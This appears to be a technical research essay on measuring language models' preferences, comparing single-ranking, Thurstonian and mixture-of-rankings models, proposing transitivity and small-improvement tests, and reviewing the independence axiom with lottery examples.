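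The mixture results are potentially more informative, because a failure also counts against softmax and Thurstonian noise. Some sets that met the 0.9 standard, including Llama 4's only one, failed the mixture test. In those sets, the model's decisions on all the pairs fit a consistent order, but no mixture can produce its pattern of probabilities.

One reason not to make too much of this is that the test has no sampling error and hardly any tolerance, so a tiny violation counts as a failure. Probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.997 fail because the first two minus the third is 1.001, just over the limit of 1. Few people would abandon a theory over that, so the size of the violations matters as well as their number.

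The other is that Wasson and colleagues tested each order of presentation separately, so a habit of picking the first option can cause a failure by itself. Suppose a softmax model prefers x to y and y to z with log-odds of 2 each, and therefore x to z with log-odds of 4. Suppose also that coming first adds 3 to an option's log-odds. If x comes first against y, y comes first against z, and z comes first against x, the log-odds become 5, 5 and 1. The probabilities are then 0.993, 0.993 and 0.731, and the triangle sum is 1.26. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders would recover 2, 2 and 4, which satisfy the inequality.

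### How pooling can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities, as many studies of AI morality do. The results became much more orderly. Four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and their rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest. Gemini's averages passed the mixture test even though all 12 of the original sets had failed it.

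For example, suppose that P(x,y), P(y,z) and P(x,z) are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 in one set, and 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40 in another. The first set has a triangle sum of 1.38. The second has the same sum when the pairs are reversed, since the model picks z over y and y over x with probability 0.99, but z over x with probability 0.60. No mixture of rankings can produce either set. However, their average is 0.5 for every pair, which an even split between any ranking and its reverse would produce.

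Pooling cannot make data fail the mixture test if a mixture fits each set, because combining those mixtures fits the average. A test on pooled data is therefore biased towards finding a mixture. When the test is for a single ranking, pooling can create a violation as well as hide one. Wasson and colleagues give the example of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

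Si finds a similar problem in pooled data from people. In a snack experiment, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity requires at least 84% for the last pair. Si shows that four groups of people, each with a fixed ranking, would produce exactly these percentages. In this experiment and another on judging images, differences between people explained the violations better than the difficulty of the comparisons did.

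Wasson and colleagues write that no model's pooled ranking matched its ranking in any individual set of descriptions. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but the paper's detailed results show that GPT-5.2's pooled ranking matches its ranking in the fourth set, in both orders.

Pooling also hides firm choices. GPT-5.2 met the 0.9 standard in six sets, but no model met it on its averages. Averaging over the six groups combines different options. "Physical harm" means trapping stray cats in the most severe group and hitting a student's hand with a ruler in the mildest, so a model could be decisive about both and look undecided on average.

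### Seven models compare fifty options

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking with noise could explain the intransitive choices of seven open-weight models. They measured how far each P(x,z) fell short of what strong transitivity requires and averaged the shortfall over all triples. Because sampling error alone produces some shortfall, they simulated 1,000 sets of answers to estimate how much to expect from a single ranking. The simulations used a fitted curve that predicts each choice probability from the gap between the two options' average win rates.

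The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases. For example, when GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues guarded against the pooling problem here by repeating the test within each of eight combinations of prompt and presentation order. The excess shortfall remained significant in every combination they report. Its typical size ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the car-crash dilemmas. An excess of 0.0002 has little practical importance, but 0.09 means that the average triple missed strong transitivity by nine percentage points more than expected from noise.

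They then fitted the mixture of rankings described earlier. This table shows the effective number of rankings for each model and task. An asterisk marks fits they flagged as unreliable.

| Model | Car-crash dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
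| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model is like a parliament whose members have coherent but different rankings. The results on factual tasks cast doubt on this. OLMo needed more rankings for city populations than for the car-crash dilemmas. Extra rankings also did not always improve prediction. Some models had three or more rankings for jokes and city populations, but the mixture's advantage on held-out pairs was small or absent for these tasks.

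Gemma 3 12B needed only one ranking for half-lives, but its choices on that task still fell short of strong transitivity by 0.04 more than noise would explain. OLMo also had one ranking on that task, and its excess was 0.08. Something other than multiple rankings must therefore cause at least part of the intransitivity, possibly unequal noise or comparisons that differ in difficulty.

### Do the two studies conflict?

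Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings often predict choices better than a single ranking does, while Wasson and colleagues found that mixtures fitted only 22% of their sets. Part of the apparent conflict comes from terminology. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, so rejecting it seems to reject them all. Their claim holds when every option gets independent noise from the same distribution, as in softmax, but not for random utility models in general, which include mixtures of rankings. Ok and Tserenjigmid reanalysed the choices of 26 people and found four who violated even weak transitivity in a way that a random utility model could explain.

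Chawla and colleagues therefore rejected a narrower claim, that one ranking with the same noise for every option explains the choices. Their result doesn't rule out the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues. Chawla and colleagues' own mixture is a random utility model, so its predictions always satisfy the triangle inequality.

The studies also differ in that Chawla and colleagues tested which of two models predicts better, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture fits exactly. A mixture can predict better than a single ranking and still be wrong. To compare the studies directly, someone could test the triangle inequality on Chawla and colleagues' data, within one prompt and one presentation order. Fitting every possible mixture would be impractical with 50 options, but checking the 19,600 triples would be easy.

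Three differences in method push the results apart:

- **Pooling.** Chawla and colleagues controlled for prompt and order when they tested the single ranking, but they fitted the mixture to answers pooled over four prompts and both orders. Since pooling favours mixtures, and two of the prompts gave the model a persona, some of the rankings may belong to the prompts. Wasson and colleagues kept the orders apart, which lets position habits cause failures.
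- **Options.** Seven wrongs of different kinds may be harder to compare than 50 road users who differ in a few traits such as age and profession. A model might also weigh a squirrel against a bake sale by some rule that it doesn't apply to other pairs.
- **Answers.** First-token probabilities are exact, so even very small violations count. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers at each model's default settings, and their reasoning models answered only after working through the question. A model's first inclination may differ from its considered choice.

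In both studies, one ranking with uniform noise describes the models poorly. In Wasson and colleagues' data it can fit at most the 13 sets that passed the mixture test, although position habits may account for some of the failures. Neither study shows whether the decisive choices are transitive, because neither tested the decisive pairs alone. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had few cycles, so decisive choices would probably pass a transitivity test, but the cycle measure also included undecided pairs.

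### Testing the decisive pairs alone

Wasson and colleagues have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so anyone could run the missing check without asking a model another question. The following procedure is a proposal.

1. For each model and group of descriptions, average the log-odds over the two presentation orders. This leaves 30 sets of 21 probabilities. Do not average over groups.
2. List the pairs on which the model reaches 0.9 for one option.
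3. Find every chain in which the model decisively picks x over y and y over z.
4. Count the chains in which it also picks x over z decisively, those in which it is undecided, and those in which it decisively picks z.
5. Repeat the count at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95.

A model whose choices reverse with presentation order, as Grok's did in the squirrel example, will have few decisive pairs after step 1 and therefore few chains. Even a perfect score would then be weak evidence of transitivity. A complete ranking of seven options contains 35 such chains, so a result based on three or four should be treated as inconclusive.

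Requiring 0.95 for the two links and only 0.9 for the direct choice would protect unanimity and softmax from chance failures when pairs are near the threshold. But the check could then no longer detect a mixture, because a mixture with both links at 0.95 or above always makes the direct choice with probability at least 0.9.

When answers are sampled, like those of Chawla and colleagues, the experimenter should confirm apparently decisive links with new trials before counting a failure of transitivity, as in the core check. Rewording the options in a broken chain would help rule out a preference for familiar wording as the cause.

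A conclusion that the choices are transitive also needs statistical support. Researchers usually assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small experiment will nearly always seem to confirm it. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that the choices are not weakly transitive and measures how far the data are from the nearest violation. Suppose a model compares three options 100 times per pair, and the better option wins 60 times in each pair. The test statistic is 4.03, just short of the 4.23 needed at the 5% level. With 61 wins in each pair, it is 4.88, and the experimenter can conclude that the choices are weakly transitive.

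Toyoda's test would not work on a model with unanimity structure. The unanimity rule predicts undecided pairs, and the test can't confirm weak transitivity if the model is evenly split on all three pairs, or if it prefers x to y and y to z but is evenly split on x and z. But an experimenter can apply the same reasoning to decisive choices by assuming that P(x,z) is at most 0.9 until the data show otherwise. Twenty trials are too few for this. A model with a true probability of 0.9 picks x all 20 times in 12% of experiments, so even a perfect score is not significant at the 5% level. With 100 trials, the model has to pick x at least 96 times. A model with a true probability of 0.99 will almost always do so, but one with a true probability of 0.95 will do so only 44% of the time.

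The experimenter does not need to correct for the number of pairs if they claim that the decisive choices are transitive only when every direct choice passes this test, because a single chain that truly fails will block the claim 95% of the time. With 50 options this standard would be too hard to meet, so it makes more sense to report the share of chains that pass and compare it with the share in answers simulated from the best-fitting softmax model and the best-fitting mixture. If the real share is well below the softmax share and close to the mixture share, the language model is probably drawing on several rankings rather than following a unanimity rule.

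Factual tasks, such as judging which of two cities has more people, would make a good comparison. If chains of decisive choices are transitive as often for cities as for moral dilemmas, the most likely reason is that the model is consistent wherever the gap between options is large, whether or not values conflict.

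## Is the undecided region incomparability or just closeness?

Transitivity can't separate unanimity structure from one noisy utility function, so the next step is to test why a pair stays undecided. A model with one noisy utility function is undecided because the two options are close in value, while a model with unanimity structure is undecided because its value systems conflict, even if the options are far apart on each of them. An experimenter can try to tell these cases apart by improving one option slightly and asking again.

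### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers developed this test for hard choices, such as those between careers or moral duties. Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974, and Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the small-improvement argument. For example, someone might compare a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher and find that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good, the extra money would have made the legal career the better of the two, so they were not equally good.

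Chang uses a choice between coffee and tea to answer the objection that one career may be better, or the two may be equal, and we just can't tell. Someone might find that neither drink tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but still not better than the coffee. She has tasted all three and is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it would be strange to insist that one of the original drinks does taste better to her but she can never know it.

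We can't use that answer for a language model, because forced choices show only how often the model picks each option. The objection that we just can't tell then becomes the single-utility noise model.

Hare (2010) describes the same attitude in *Take the sugar*, with four items instead of three. He has no preference between A and B. He prefers an improved A (A+) to A and an improved B (B+) to B, but has no preference between A+ and B or between B+ and A. The fourth item makes the test much stronger.

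Chang thinks such options may be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Choices alone can't distinguish parity from incomparability, because in both cases it may be reasonable to pick either option, even after a small improvement to one of them.

### Why one sweetener is not enough

A sweetener breaks an exact tie, but an undecided pair need not be an exact tie. Luce (1956) pointed out in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* that people discriminate utility imperfectly, so indifference need not be transitive. He imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and 401 cups ranging from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. She has only one ranking, from less sugar to more, and clearly prefers the first cup to the last, but she can't tell any cup from the next.

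The same thing happens in a softmax model with a decision threshold. Suppose A has a utility of 0, B has 1.2 and the improved A has 2.4.

| Choice | Utility gap | Choice probability | At a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved A over A | 2.4 | 0.92 | Decisive |
| B over A | 1.2 | 0.77 | Undecided |
| Improved A over B | 1.2 | 0.77 | Undecided |

The improved version of A is clearly preferred to the original, but the comparison between B and each version is undecided. An experimenter who recorded only "decisive" or "undecided" would conclude that A and B are incomparable, although one utility function produced every choice.

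The choice probabilities are more informative. The model picks A over B 23% of the time and the improved A over B 77% of the time, so the sweetener had a large effect. Under softmax, improving A must raise the log-odds of choosing it over B by exactly the log-odds of choosing the improved A over the original. A much smaller rise would count against softmax, but a Thurstonian model can also produce a small rise if B's utility is noisy.

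### Two patterns that one equally noisy utility cannot produce

A stronger test looks for patterns that a whole family of single-utility models rules out. Suppose that the choice probability depends only on the gap between two utilities and increases with it. Softmax is one such model, but the exact formula doesn't matter. A threshold of 0.9 then corresponds to a fixed gap L (about 2.2 for softmax), and the model decisively picks x over y when

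u(x) − u(y) ≥ L.

Luce called a relation of this kind a semiorder. Two patterns can never occur in one.

In the **long chain** pattern, the model decisively picks x over y and y over z, but is undecided between x and a fourth option, B, and also between B and z. This is impossible in a semiorder because the two decisive steps put x at least 2L above z. If B were within L of both x and z, they would be less than 2L apart.

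**The crosswise pattern.** The model decisively picks an improved A over A and an improved B over B, but is undecided between the improved A and B and between the improved B and A. Write A⁺ and B⁺ for the improved options. Then

[u(A⁺) − u(B)] + [u(B⁺) − u(A)] = [u(A⁺) − u(A)] + [u(B⁺) − u(B)] ≥ 2L.

The two crosswise gaps add up to at least 2L, so at least one of them reaches L, and that choice must be decisive.

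Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved the converse in 1958, that if a strict preference relation over finitely many options contains neither pattern, some utility function with a fixed threshold reproduces it. Checking for the two patterns is therefore a complete test of this family at any one threshold. If an experimenter finds neither, the division into decisive and undecided pairs can't rule out a single equally noisy utility function, however many sweeteners the experiment includes.

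Unanimity allows both patterns. Suppose each option has two scores. In the long chain (3,3), (2,2), (1,1), every option is higher than (0,4) on the first score and lower on the second, so all three comparisons with (0,4) are undecided. The options A⁺ = (3,1), A = (2,0), B⁺ = (1,3) and B = (0,2) give the crosswise pattern.

| Pair | First score | Second score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A⁺ and A | 3 beats 2 | 1 beats 0 | A⁺ preferred |
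| B⁺ and B | 1 beats 0 | 3 beats 2 | B⁺ preferred |
| A⁺ and B | 3 beats 0 | 1 loses to 2 | Undecided |
| B⁺ and A | 1 loses to 2 | 3 beats 0 | Undecided |

No weighted average of the scores can reproduce this. If the first score has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, each improvement adds 1 point. A⁺ leads B by 4w − 1 points, and B⁺ leads A by 3 − 4w points. These leads add up to 2 for any w, so at least one of them is 1 point or more, which makes that crosswise choice at least as firm as the choice between an option and its own improvement.

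Hare's four items have this structure. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) gives another example with four trades. A consumer can give up two apples for three or four oranges, or two oranges for three or four apples. The extra piece of fruit improves each trade, but a consumer with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges need not prefer either improved trade to the original version of the other.

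It is not yet known whether either pattern appears in a language model's decisive and undecided pairs, because Chawla and colleagues based their case against a single ranking on all the choices, including very uncertain ones. The first-token probabilities that Wasson and colleagues published for comparisons of moral wrongs would allow a quick check. Averaging over presentation order leaves 30 sets of seven options, and each set contains 35 groups of four, which gives 1,050 groups in total.

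### False alarms and surviving rivals

Sampling error can create a crosswise pattern. If A and B are equally good and both improvements are exactly at the threshold, all four true probabilities are 0.9. In 20 trials, each choice reaches 18 wins about 68% of the time. The two improvements will pass and the two crosswise choices fail in about 5% of experiments. Fifty options contain 230,300 groups of four, so searching them all could produce thousands of false alarms. It is better to build the groups in advance and, as in the other checks, to confirm any pattern with new trials and simulated data.

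An experimenter can also drop the threshold and use the log-odds directly. Under softmax, the sum of the log-odds for the two improvements equals the sum for the two crosswise choices. If each improvement wins 95% of the time and each crosswise choice is an even split, the first sum is 5.9 and the second is 0. This very large discrepancy can't arise just because a result fell on one side of a threshold.

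A persona mixture also passes this test. If one persona ranks options by the first score, another ranks them by the second, and each supplies half of the answers, the model always picks A⁺ over A but picks A⁺ over B half the time. The crosswise pattern is therefore evidence for several rankings but not for unanimity, and the experimenter still needs the fixed-weights test to distinguish a unanimity rule from a persona mixture.

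The pattern could also come from a single utility function if some comparisons are harder than others, as in the phone-plan experiments of Shubatt and Yang. An option and its improved version are easy to compare because they are nearly identical, while A and B are harder to compare because they differ in kind. This is again the objection that one option is better and we can't tell which.

Chang's second reply to that objection does carry over to language models to some extent. In her example, a hiring committee reads everything two philosophers have written, consults experts, argues at length, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She argues that after so much work, the committee has positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. The equivalent for a language model is to let it reason before it answers. Reasoning should settle many comparisons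 that are merely difficult, but it is less likely to settle a conflict between value systems. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model might pick a value system at random while reasoning and then follow it firmly.

### When one option is simply noisy

In the earlier Thurstonian example, the comparisons between the very noisy holiday and both $1,000 and $1,100 were undecided. An option that noisy can also produce the long chain. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 4, 2 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. The Thurstonian formula gives these probabilities.

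| Choice | Probability |
|---|---|
| x over y | 0.998 |
| y over z | 0.998 |
| x over B | 0.69 |
| y over B | 0.50 |
| z over B | 0.31 |

B is undecided against the whole chain, even though there is only one utility function. An experimenter who finds long chains should therefore also fit the Thurstonian model and check whether it predicts new undecided pairs as well as a unanimity rule does.

The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed a very similar idea, in which each option has a range of values instead of a single number, and one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), Chang showed that this rule leaves too little room for small improvements. Suppose A and B have overlapping ranges, and A's reaches at least as high as B's. An improved A is better than A only if its range lies wholly above A's, but then it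 also lies wholly above B's, so the improved A beats B too. Ranges can therefore never produce the crosswise pattern, though they can produce the long chain when one wide range overlaps several narrow ones.

Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, also rejected ranges. He replaced them with a set of preference orderings that a rational person might have, and used a unanimity rule, under which one option is better than another when all of these orderings rank it higher.

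The Thurstonian model is slightly more flexible than Gert's ranges. If A and A⁺ have means of 0.85 and 1.05 and standard deviations of 0.1, and B and B⁺ have means of 0 and 1.9 and standard deviations of 1, then A⁺ beats A and B⁺ beats B more than 90% of the time. A⁺ beats B with a probability of 0.85, as does B⁺ against A, so a threshold of 0.9 would classify both of these comparisons as undecided.

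But this has a limit. Let V be the sum of the four variances. For both improvements to reach 0.9, the two gaps must add up to at least 1.28√V. The crosswise gaps have the same sum, and the two noise terms that divide them in the Thurstonian formula add up to at most √(2V). At least one crosswise gap must therefore be at least 1.28/√2 = 0.91 times its noise term, which gives a probability of at least 0.82.

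Therefore, no Thurstonian model with independent noise can produce a crosswise pattern in which both improvements reach 0.9 and both crosswise choices stay between 0.2 and 0.8. These thresholds also prevent many false alarms from sampling error. No similar thresholds rule out these models for the long chain, since a noisy enough option can be near 0.5 against everything. An experimenter who can test only one of the two patterns should test the crosswise one.

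Another useful check is whether indecision belongs to particular pairs or to particular options. If an option's value is noisy, the model should be undecided between it and options of every kind, including a better version of the same option. With a standard deviation of 4, B would need to improve by about 7.3 before the model chose the improved version over the original 90% of the time. If a model can't choose between a holiday and $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000 but reliably prefers eight days of holiday to seven, independent noise in the value of holidays is a poor explanation for its indecision.

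Another of Chang's examples helps to count value systems. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are all on a par for taste. A mixture of apple and orange might taste better than either alone but not better than pineapple, and the same might hold for the other two mixtures. Two rankings can't produce this pattern. If two rankings leave three options undecided against one another, they must put them in opposite orders, with the same option in the middle of both. Anything that beats the two outer options on both rankings then beats the middle one too. An experimenter who found the juice pattern in a model's decisive choices would know that at least three utility functions were necessary, but not whether there were more.

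### Seven-step value ladders

*Incoherent Values?*, by Ajayi and colleagues, is the closest thing to a large sweetener test on language models. They took outcomes from the study by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step scale. One scale starts with a person who feels "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes. The fourth step is the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes", and the seventh is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

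Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people revised 35 of them. Ajayi and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 as a judge, and dropped ladders if it failed to rank the steps in the intended order or found strong evidence that they changed something else as well. This left 100 of the original 146. They tested 16 model configurations in two ways. In one, the models compared the steps of a ladder with each other. In the other, they compared every step with 30 outside statements, 20 times each. Each combination of a ladder and an outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, p₁ to p₇, and each configuration has 3,000 such curves. A curve counts as coherent if it never falls:

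p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

On average, models ranked the steps within a ladder correctly 97.3% of the time, but only 59.5% of the curves against outside statements never fell. The next table shows the percentage of curves that never fell.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
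| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | Not tested |
| Mistral Small | Not tested | 59.8 |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | Not tested |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 | Not tested |

Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models tested with and without it. Size had no consistent effect, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models' values are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues claimed.

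Some of the falls are serious because they make the model's decisive choices intransitive. This happens when a model firmly prefers step 5 to an outside statement and step 6 to step 5, but not step 6 to the statement. A fall from 0.60 to 0.55 is less serious, because both rates are undecided and the unanimity rule allows them to vary freely. The 59.5% figure does not distinguish the two kinds. Serious falls may be common, because all the trials ran at temperature 0, where a win rate will usually be close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

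Wording may explain other falls in win rate. When Ajayi and colleagues compared the happiness ladder with saving an alligator from death, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's win rate fell from step 3 to step 4 and again from step 6 to step 7. Step 3 is a 22-word description of mild happiness, while step 4 is the original seven-word sentence. A model that favours detailed descriptions could therefore choose step 3 more often.

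Ajayi and colleagues also found more falls in contested areas. With reasoning off, 68% of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. They suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. Unanimity structure would fit this, because it constrains fewer win rates when value systems conflict. But the religion figure comes from a single ladder and the personal freedom figure from three, so the difference is weak evidence.

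### Why a flat curve passes

The test allows equal win rates, so a flat curve counts as coherent. A model that always picked the first option would have a win rate of 0.5 at every step against every statement, so it would score 100%.

This affects how to read the top of the table. Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its individual curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. GLM-4.5 Base had such a trend in 87.4% of its curves but came last on the main score. The scoring method may partly explain its position. Its win rates came from exact token probabilities, which are almost never equal, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

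Opus 4.6 can tell the steps apart, since it ranked them correctly about 98% of the time within ladders. Its curves could still be flat for two reasons. The outside statement may be so much better or worse than the whole ladder that the win rate stays at 0 or 1. Or Opus may be undecided at every step, with a win rate near 0.5 throughout. The second case would be an extreme version of the long chain, with seven clearly ranked options all undecided against one outsider. The average curve can't distinguish these cases, because a mixture of zeros and ones also averages to somewhere in the middle. Most win rates were reportedly near 0 or 1, which suggests that the first case is more common.

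### How wide is the undecided zone?

Chang describes a thought experiment that resembles a ladder with very small steps. A legal career starts out clearly worse than a philosophical one, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until the legal career is clearly better. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, there must be a zone in between where neither is better. She argues that this zone can't be a single point of equality, because then raising the salary by a dollar, from 50 cents below that point to 50 cents above it, would turn a worse career into a better one.

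For a language model, an undecided zone doesn't establish incomparability, because noise creates one too. The zone's width is more useful. Under a single equally noisy utility function, the options that are undecided against B lie less than L above or below it, a range narrower than 2L. Three options with decisive preferences between them span at least 2L, so they can't all be undecided against B. If a model decisively prefers each rung of a seven-rung ladder to the one below, a single utility function therefore allows at most two rungs to be undecided against any outside statement, while the unanimity rule allows all seven.

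Nobody appears to have measured these widths, but the records that Ajayi and colleagues collected would allow a first attempt. The team plans to release its ladders and code, and an experimenter with the individual answers could proceed as follows.

1. For each model, keep only ladder steps that it ranks the same way in both presentation orders.
2. Label each step as winning, losing or undecided against each outside statement.
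3. Count the undecided steps in each curve, and report how many curves have three or more.
4. Check whether the wide zones belong to a few outside statements, whatever the ladder, or to particular combinations of ladder and statement.

Ajayi and colleagues already have labels for step 2. They call a step indeterminate if the 95% confidence interval around its win rate includes 0.5, which with 20 trials means 6 to 14 wins. A threshold of 0.9 is stricter and leaves 3 to 17 wins undecided.

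At temperature 0, a model that favours whichever option comes first will pick the better option in both orders only if the utility gap is larger than the boost from coming first. If that boost is the same for all pairs, it acts as a fixed threshold, just as L does, so the limit of two undecided steps still applies.

However, the boost may not be the same. If it is stronger when the options differ in kind, it will widen the zone against outside statements even without any conflict of values. Buchanan and Foster note that an indifferent model with no position bias should give each label half the probability, so the logits in the two orders would show how much of each 0.5 comes from position.

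Step 4 checks for noisy options. If one statement about religion has a wide undecided zone against all 100 ladders, that statement is probably noisy. If the zone is wide against ladders about personal freedom but narrow against ladders about money, the statement's noise alone is not enough to explain the result.

The width also allows a more precise core agreement check. Suppose three personas all prefer an outside statement to the bottom statement of a ladder, and switch to preferring the ladder's statement at steps 3, 4 and 6 respectively. The next table shows what the unconditioned model should do if the personas have equal weights and make no errors.

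| Step | Personas that prefer the ladder option | Persona mixture | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 | Outside statement |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | Outside statement |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | Undecided |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | Undecided |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | Undecided |
| 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 | Ladder option |
| 7 | 3 of 3 | 1 | Ladder option |

Under the unanimity rule, the undecided zone should start where the first persona switches and end where the last one does, so it should be wider on ladders where those switches are further apart. A single equally noisy utility function predicts no such relationship, because the width of its undecided zone depends only on the noise and the size of the steps. The mixture predicts the same zone as the unanimity rule, but also predicts the win rates inside it.

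Running this experiment at temperature 1 with the unconditioned model and six personas would cost about $70, based on the $9.97 that Ajayi and colleagues spent on about 420,000 answers from GLM-4.5 Hybrid with reasoning off.

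## Do decisive preferences survive mixing with a common lottery?

The multi-utility theorem requires independence as well as transitivity, so firm choices that break independence cannot come from agreement among expected-utility functions. Economists have tested this axiom on people since the 1950s, often with a pair like this one:

- **A:** $3,000 for sure.
- **B:** an 80% chance of $4,000, and otherwise nothing.

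Now suppose that whichever option the person picks takes effect only a quarter of the time and pays nothing otherwise. A turns into C, a 25% chance of $3,000, and B turns into D, a 20% chance of $4,000. This mixes both options with the same third lottery, a sure $0, in the same proportion. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

Many people's preferences reverse when the options are mixed with a common lottery. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested such pairs in 1979, 80% of people chose A over B, but 65% chose D over C (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026, *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*). Economists call this the common ratio effect, a form of the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais described in 1953.

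### Why agreement survives mixing

Take any utility function u, two lotteries p and q, a third lottery r and a weight α between 0 and 1. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so r cancels when we compare the two mixtures:

E[u] of (αp + (1−α)r) − E[u] of (αq + (1−α)r) = α × (E_p[u] − E_q[u]).

Mixing p and q with a common lottery shrinks the difference between their expected utilities but never changes its sign. If every utility function in a set ranks p at least as high as q, and one ranks it strictly higher, the same is true after mixing. For the same reason, functions that disagree about p and q still disagree after mixing.

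The next table uses two utility functions. The first equals the amount of money, and the second equals the square root of that amount, which makes an agent cautious about risk.

| Choice | Money | Square root of money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000, or a 60% chance of $4,000 | 3,000 beats 2,400 | 54.8 beats 37.9 | $3,000 preferred |
| 25% chance of $3,000, or 15% chance of $4,000 | 750 beats 600 | 13.7 beats 9.5 | Chance of $3,000 preferred |
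| $3,000, or an 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,000 loses to 3,200 | 54.8 beats 50.6 | Undecided |
| 25% chance of $3,000, or 20% chance of $4,000 | 750 loses to 800 | 13.7 beats 12.6 | Undecided |

### Noise in the answer or noise in the utility

A model with one expected-utility function and softmax noise also has underlying preferences that satisfy independence, but its choices may appear to violate it. If the utility gap between two options is 3, the model picks the better one with probability 0.95. Mixing both options with a common lottery, with a weight of 0.2 on the originals, shrinks the gap to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65, so the choice is no longer decisive even though the utility function is the same. For the probability to be 0.9 after this much mixing, it would have to start at 0.99998.

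*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) fits a model of this kind to the choices of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A sensitivity parameter multiplies the expected-utility gap, so higher values mean fewer errors. Mixing at a weight of 0.2 has the same effect on choices as cutting that parameter to a fifth.

Random expected utility, a model that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer characterised in 2006, puts the noise somewhere else. Each time the agent chooses, it draws a whole utility function at random and then maximises expected utility without error. Mixing shrinks the gap for every function it might draw, but reverses none of them, so the same draws favour the same option and the choice probability stays put. Gul and Pesendorfer's central axiom, linearity, states this directly:

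P(p,q) = P(αp + (1−α)r, αq + (1−α)r).

Independence for choice probabilities requires that mixing both options with a common lottery leave the probability of choosing each one unchanged. Softmax noise on expected utility violates this whenever the options' expected utilities differ. Echenique and Tserenjigmid give an example in which an agent with additive noise always chooses a 90% chance of $30 over $10. When both options take effect only a quarter of the time, the agent picks the $10 option in 21% of trials.

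If each persona maximises expected utility without error, a persona mixture is a random expected utility model. In that case, an experimenter can learn more about the personas from choices among lotteries than from choices among sure outcomes. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof of Gul and Pesendorfer's result that only one distribution of utility functions fits an agent's choices among lotteries.

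Suppose a model draws the money function two thirds of the time and the square-root function one third of the time, and we offer it a choice between $3,000 for certain and a chance of $4,000, with nothing if it loses. Under the money function, the model gambles when the chance exceeds 75%, and under the square-root function, when it exceeds 87%. The probability of gambling is therefore 0 below 75%, 0.67 between 75% and 87%, and 1 above 87%. The positions of the jumps identify the utility functions and their heights identify the weights, which the experimenter can compare with personas measured separately.

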